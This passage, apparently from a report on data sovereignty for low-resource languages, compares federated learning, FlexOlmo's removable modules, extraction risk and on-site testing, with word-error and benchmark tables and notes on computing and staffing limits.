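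For speech, this method seriously reduces quality. In *Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, Luque, Sant and López (2026) split 686 hours of audiobooks in eight European languages among 316 simulated participants, one for each speaker. In every round, about 94 of them trained the recogniser on their own recordings. The table compares the resulting word error rates with those of the same system trained on all the recordings in one place.

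| Language | Speakers | Hours | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | 252 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| English | 256 | 105 | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Portuguese | 5 | 19 | 9.3% | 22.5% |
| Polish | 1 | 26 | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Dutch | 4 | 13 | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| All eight | 316 | 686 | 7.2% | 14.2% |

The languages with the fewest speakers and hours of data lost the most accuracy. The only Polish speaker would have taken part in about 12 of the 40 training rounds, and the server averaged that speaker's changes with changes that came mostly from English speakers. A better language component and separate tuning of the system's parts cut the overall error rate to 11.7%, but pooled training with the same component reached 6.6%.

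When the researchers gave every participant a random mix of languages, the error rate was still 12.8%, so most of the loss in accuracy came from splitting up the training rather than from separating the languages. The comparison slightly favours pooling because a few test speakers also appeared in the pooled training data. None of these languages is low-resource outside this dataset.

Training across two universities might lose much less accuracy than training across 316 single speakers. If universities in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam each kept their own 500 hours of Swahili recordings and exchanged only model updates, each would train on many speakers between exchanges. Nobody appears to have tried this. No recordings would cross the border, but it is unclear whether Kenyan law would treat the updates as personal data. That might depend on whether someone could reconstruct a speaker's words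 from them.

In the chatbot experiment, training a separate model for each language worked better in all eight languages than a federation in which each participant held one language. Federated learning did much better when each participant held several languages, but Sant and colleagues got that mix by moving examples between participants, which data owners want to avoid. An organisation that already works in several languages, such as an Indian state broadcaster, would not need to move data. Federation also needed far less computing than training eight separate models (43 times less in the one-language version), though partly because it stopped improving early.

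Other results are more favourable. Sant and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which federated fine-tuning of multilingual models came close to pooled training, and sometimes beat it, even when each site had data in a different language. *Breaking Physical and Linguistic Borders* (2025) describes prompt tuning, which trains only a small component that shapes the model's input. A federated version raised accuracy by 6.9% and cut computation and communication by more than 99% compared with fine-tuning locally in one language.

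Hate-speech filters may be the best use for federated learning, since the messages they learn from are often too private to share. Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues (2024), in *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities*, collected sentences about particular groups, such as Afrikaans sentences about Black people and LGBTQ people. They simulated four participants, two working in Afrikaans and two in Russian, and gave each between 3 and 15 labelled sentences. With nine sentences per participant, federated filters had F1 scores 1 to 6 points higher than filters that each participant trained alone. With three, their scores were more often lower than higher, by up to 14 points.

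The best filters scored about 70, so they would still make many mistakes. But Perspective API, a widely used outside tool, does not support Afrikaans and often did worse than both kinds of filter, although it did well in Russian. The simulation ran on one machine, and in practice users would have to label their own messages.

A participant in a federation can stop sending updates at any time, but it cannot take back the earlier ones because the server has already averaged them into a model that the other participants hold.

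### Modules that an owner can remove

FlexOlmo, a method developed by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and several universities, solves part of that problem by keeping each owner's contribution in a separate module of the model (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025). The starting point is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes it, and adds a new module that starts out identical to part of the frozen model. The owner then trains only the module on its private data, with the frozen model running alongside it. This keeps the module compatible with others whose owners have never seen each other's data.

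The owner hands over the finished module and a short numerical description of the text it suits. The modules can then work together without further training. For each token, a router compares the descriptions with the text so far and mixes the output of the best-matching modules:

$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_i(x)\,M_i(x)$$

Here x is the model's internal representation of the token, M_i(x) is module i's output for x, and p_i(x) is the weight the router gives that module. The public model is one of the modules. In the full version, the router uses four of the eight modules at a time.

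Shi and colleagues used text that was available to them and treated it as private. The table gives average scores on 24 tests for a version with modules for mathematics, computer code and educational text.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| Public model plus three separately trained modules | 47.8 |
| All the text pooled, same computing budget | 46.3 |
| All the text pooled, twice the computing budget | 51.5 |

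Keeping the data separate lowered the score by 3.7 points compared with the best model trained on pooled data, but there was no loss compared with a pooled model that used the same amount of computation. Most of the gain came from subjects in which the public model had done poorly, with scores rising from 8 to 51 in mathematics and from 1 to 17 in coding. A language with almost no public text might benefit in the same way, but the experiment covered subjects rather than languages, mainly in English, and no one appears to have repeated it with a low-resource language.

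The method may not work as well for languages with little text. Each owner trained its module on 50 billion tokens. To reach that total, the Swahili text that Yu and colleagues found would have to be repeated 17 times, and the Tswana text more than 500 times. The owner also trains only part of the model, so a public model that handles Tswana poorly gives the module little to build on. But Tswana looks so unlike English that the router should rarely confuse the two.

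The owner can withdraw by having the operator delete the module, with no retraining. When Shi and colleagues deleted a news module from the full version, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. Developers have no reliable way to remove the effect of particular data from an ordinary model after training. Removable modules therefore fit the Kenyan rule that transfer agreements must provide for return or deletion better than ordinary models do. But the operator can delete the module only from copies it controls. Anyone who has downloaded a published version keeps every module in it, so an owner can fully withdraw only if the module has not been released openly.

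The method also needs a developer willing to build models this way. Shi and colleagues have done so, but there is no sign that the companies behind the main chatbots would accept a module from a radio station.

### How much a trained model gives away

Updates, adapters and modules all contain traces of the data. Shi and colleagues tested how much an outsider could recover. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and generated ten continuations of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

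A model trained on the mathematics text produced 1.6% of the documents, and the combined FlexOlmo model produced 0.7%. A model that had never seen the text produced 0.1%, presumably because some openings have only one likely continuation. Shi and colleagues think many owners could accept the FlexOlmo rate.

The danger of leaked text is probably greater for a small language, partly because owners of small collections have to repeat their text more in training. The mathematics module was trained on its text three times. When the researchers trained a model on a small dataset 100 times over to check their method, it reproduced 60% of the documents. Ginn and colleagues went through the Vamale sentences 25 times. Nobody seems to have measured extraction from models of endangered languages, where a leaked text might be a sacred story or an interview with a named elder.

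Owners can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single document noticeably affects the result. Shi and colleagues recommend it for private or sensitive data but did not test how much it lowers the model's quality. The loss is likely to be greater for small collections, because each document makes up more of the training data. An owner could also keep the model on its own servers and let outsiders use it only as a service, as Te Hiku Media does with its recogniser. Outsiders could still try to extract text through the service, but the owner could notice, limit their requests or block them.

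### Testing a model on site

A community can also learn how well someone else's model works without revealing its data. The community chooses which model to test, downloads it, runs it on its own questions or recordings, and reports only the score. Testing does not improve the model, so speakers benefit only if a developer fixes the problems or users switch to a better model. Private tests, including the local safety sets that communities build for filters, stay useful longer than public ones because developers cannot train on the questions.

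This works for open models. To test a closed one, the owner normally has to send its test questions to the company's servers. Ginn and colleagues left closed models out of their comparison partly because language communities often do not want a third party to receive their data. The company could instead install its model on the owner's machines, but then it would have to worry about the model being copied.

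A local test can also keep a bad tool out of use. In an earlier study that Ginn and colleagues describe, linguists found a glossing model so inaccurate in two of three languages that correcting its labels would take more work than labelling the text from scratch. Ginn's team found that a simple measure of how well PolyGloss predicts a sample of labelled sentences tracks its error rate very closely. A language project could run that check on a few dozen of its own labelled sentences and turn off the automatic labels if the expected error rate is too high.

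### Machines and people

Most of these methods move work from the developer to the data owner. In ordinary federated learning, every participant has to store and train a complete model. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) says this is far beyond most participants when the model is a large language model. Adapters reduce the training and the data sent, but the whole model still has to fit in the machine's memory. In *Lightweight Cross-Lingual Federated Prompt Tuning for Low-Resource Languages*, Azam, Razzak and Jameel report a method that cuts graphics memory use by 90% and trains 16% of the parameters.

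FlexOlmo requires more computing power. Training the public model took three days on 512 NVIDIA H100 processors. At that pace, training on an owner's 50 billion tokens would take roughly 77 processor-days, or about ten days on eight H100s. That might be possible for Te Hiku Media, which has eight powerful chips, but not for most community stations. The full model also takes a lot of computing power to run, with 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active at a time.

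The shortage of computing power is worst in the countries with many languages. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 232 papers, lists 21 countries with more than 100 living languages, 12 of them low- or lower-middle-income. A phone typically has 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory, while even a 7-billion-parameter model stored at reduced precision needs more than 8. Making a model smaller often harms its performance in its weaker languages first. A government that wants to keep data at home could therefore do more for speakers by paying for a shared national computing centre than by tightening its export rules, as long as the archives and stations trust whoever runs it.

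Staff may be harder to find than machines. A station with three employees is unlikely to have someone who can prepare the data, start the training and notice when the result is bad. For narrow tasks, software could do much of this work. Ginn and colleagues suggest that a glossing program could train a new adapter overnight on the data the linguist labelled that day, and they plan to work with the developers of ELAN and FLEx, two programs that language documenters already use.
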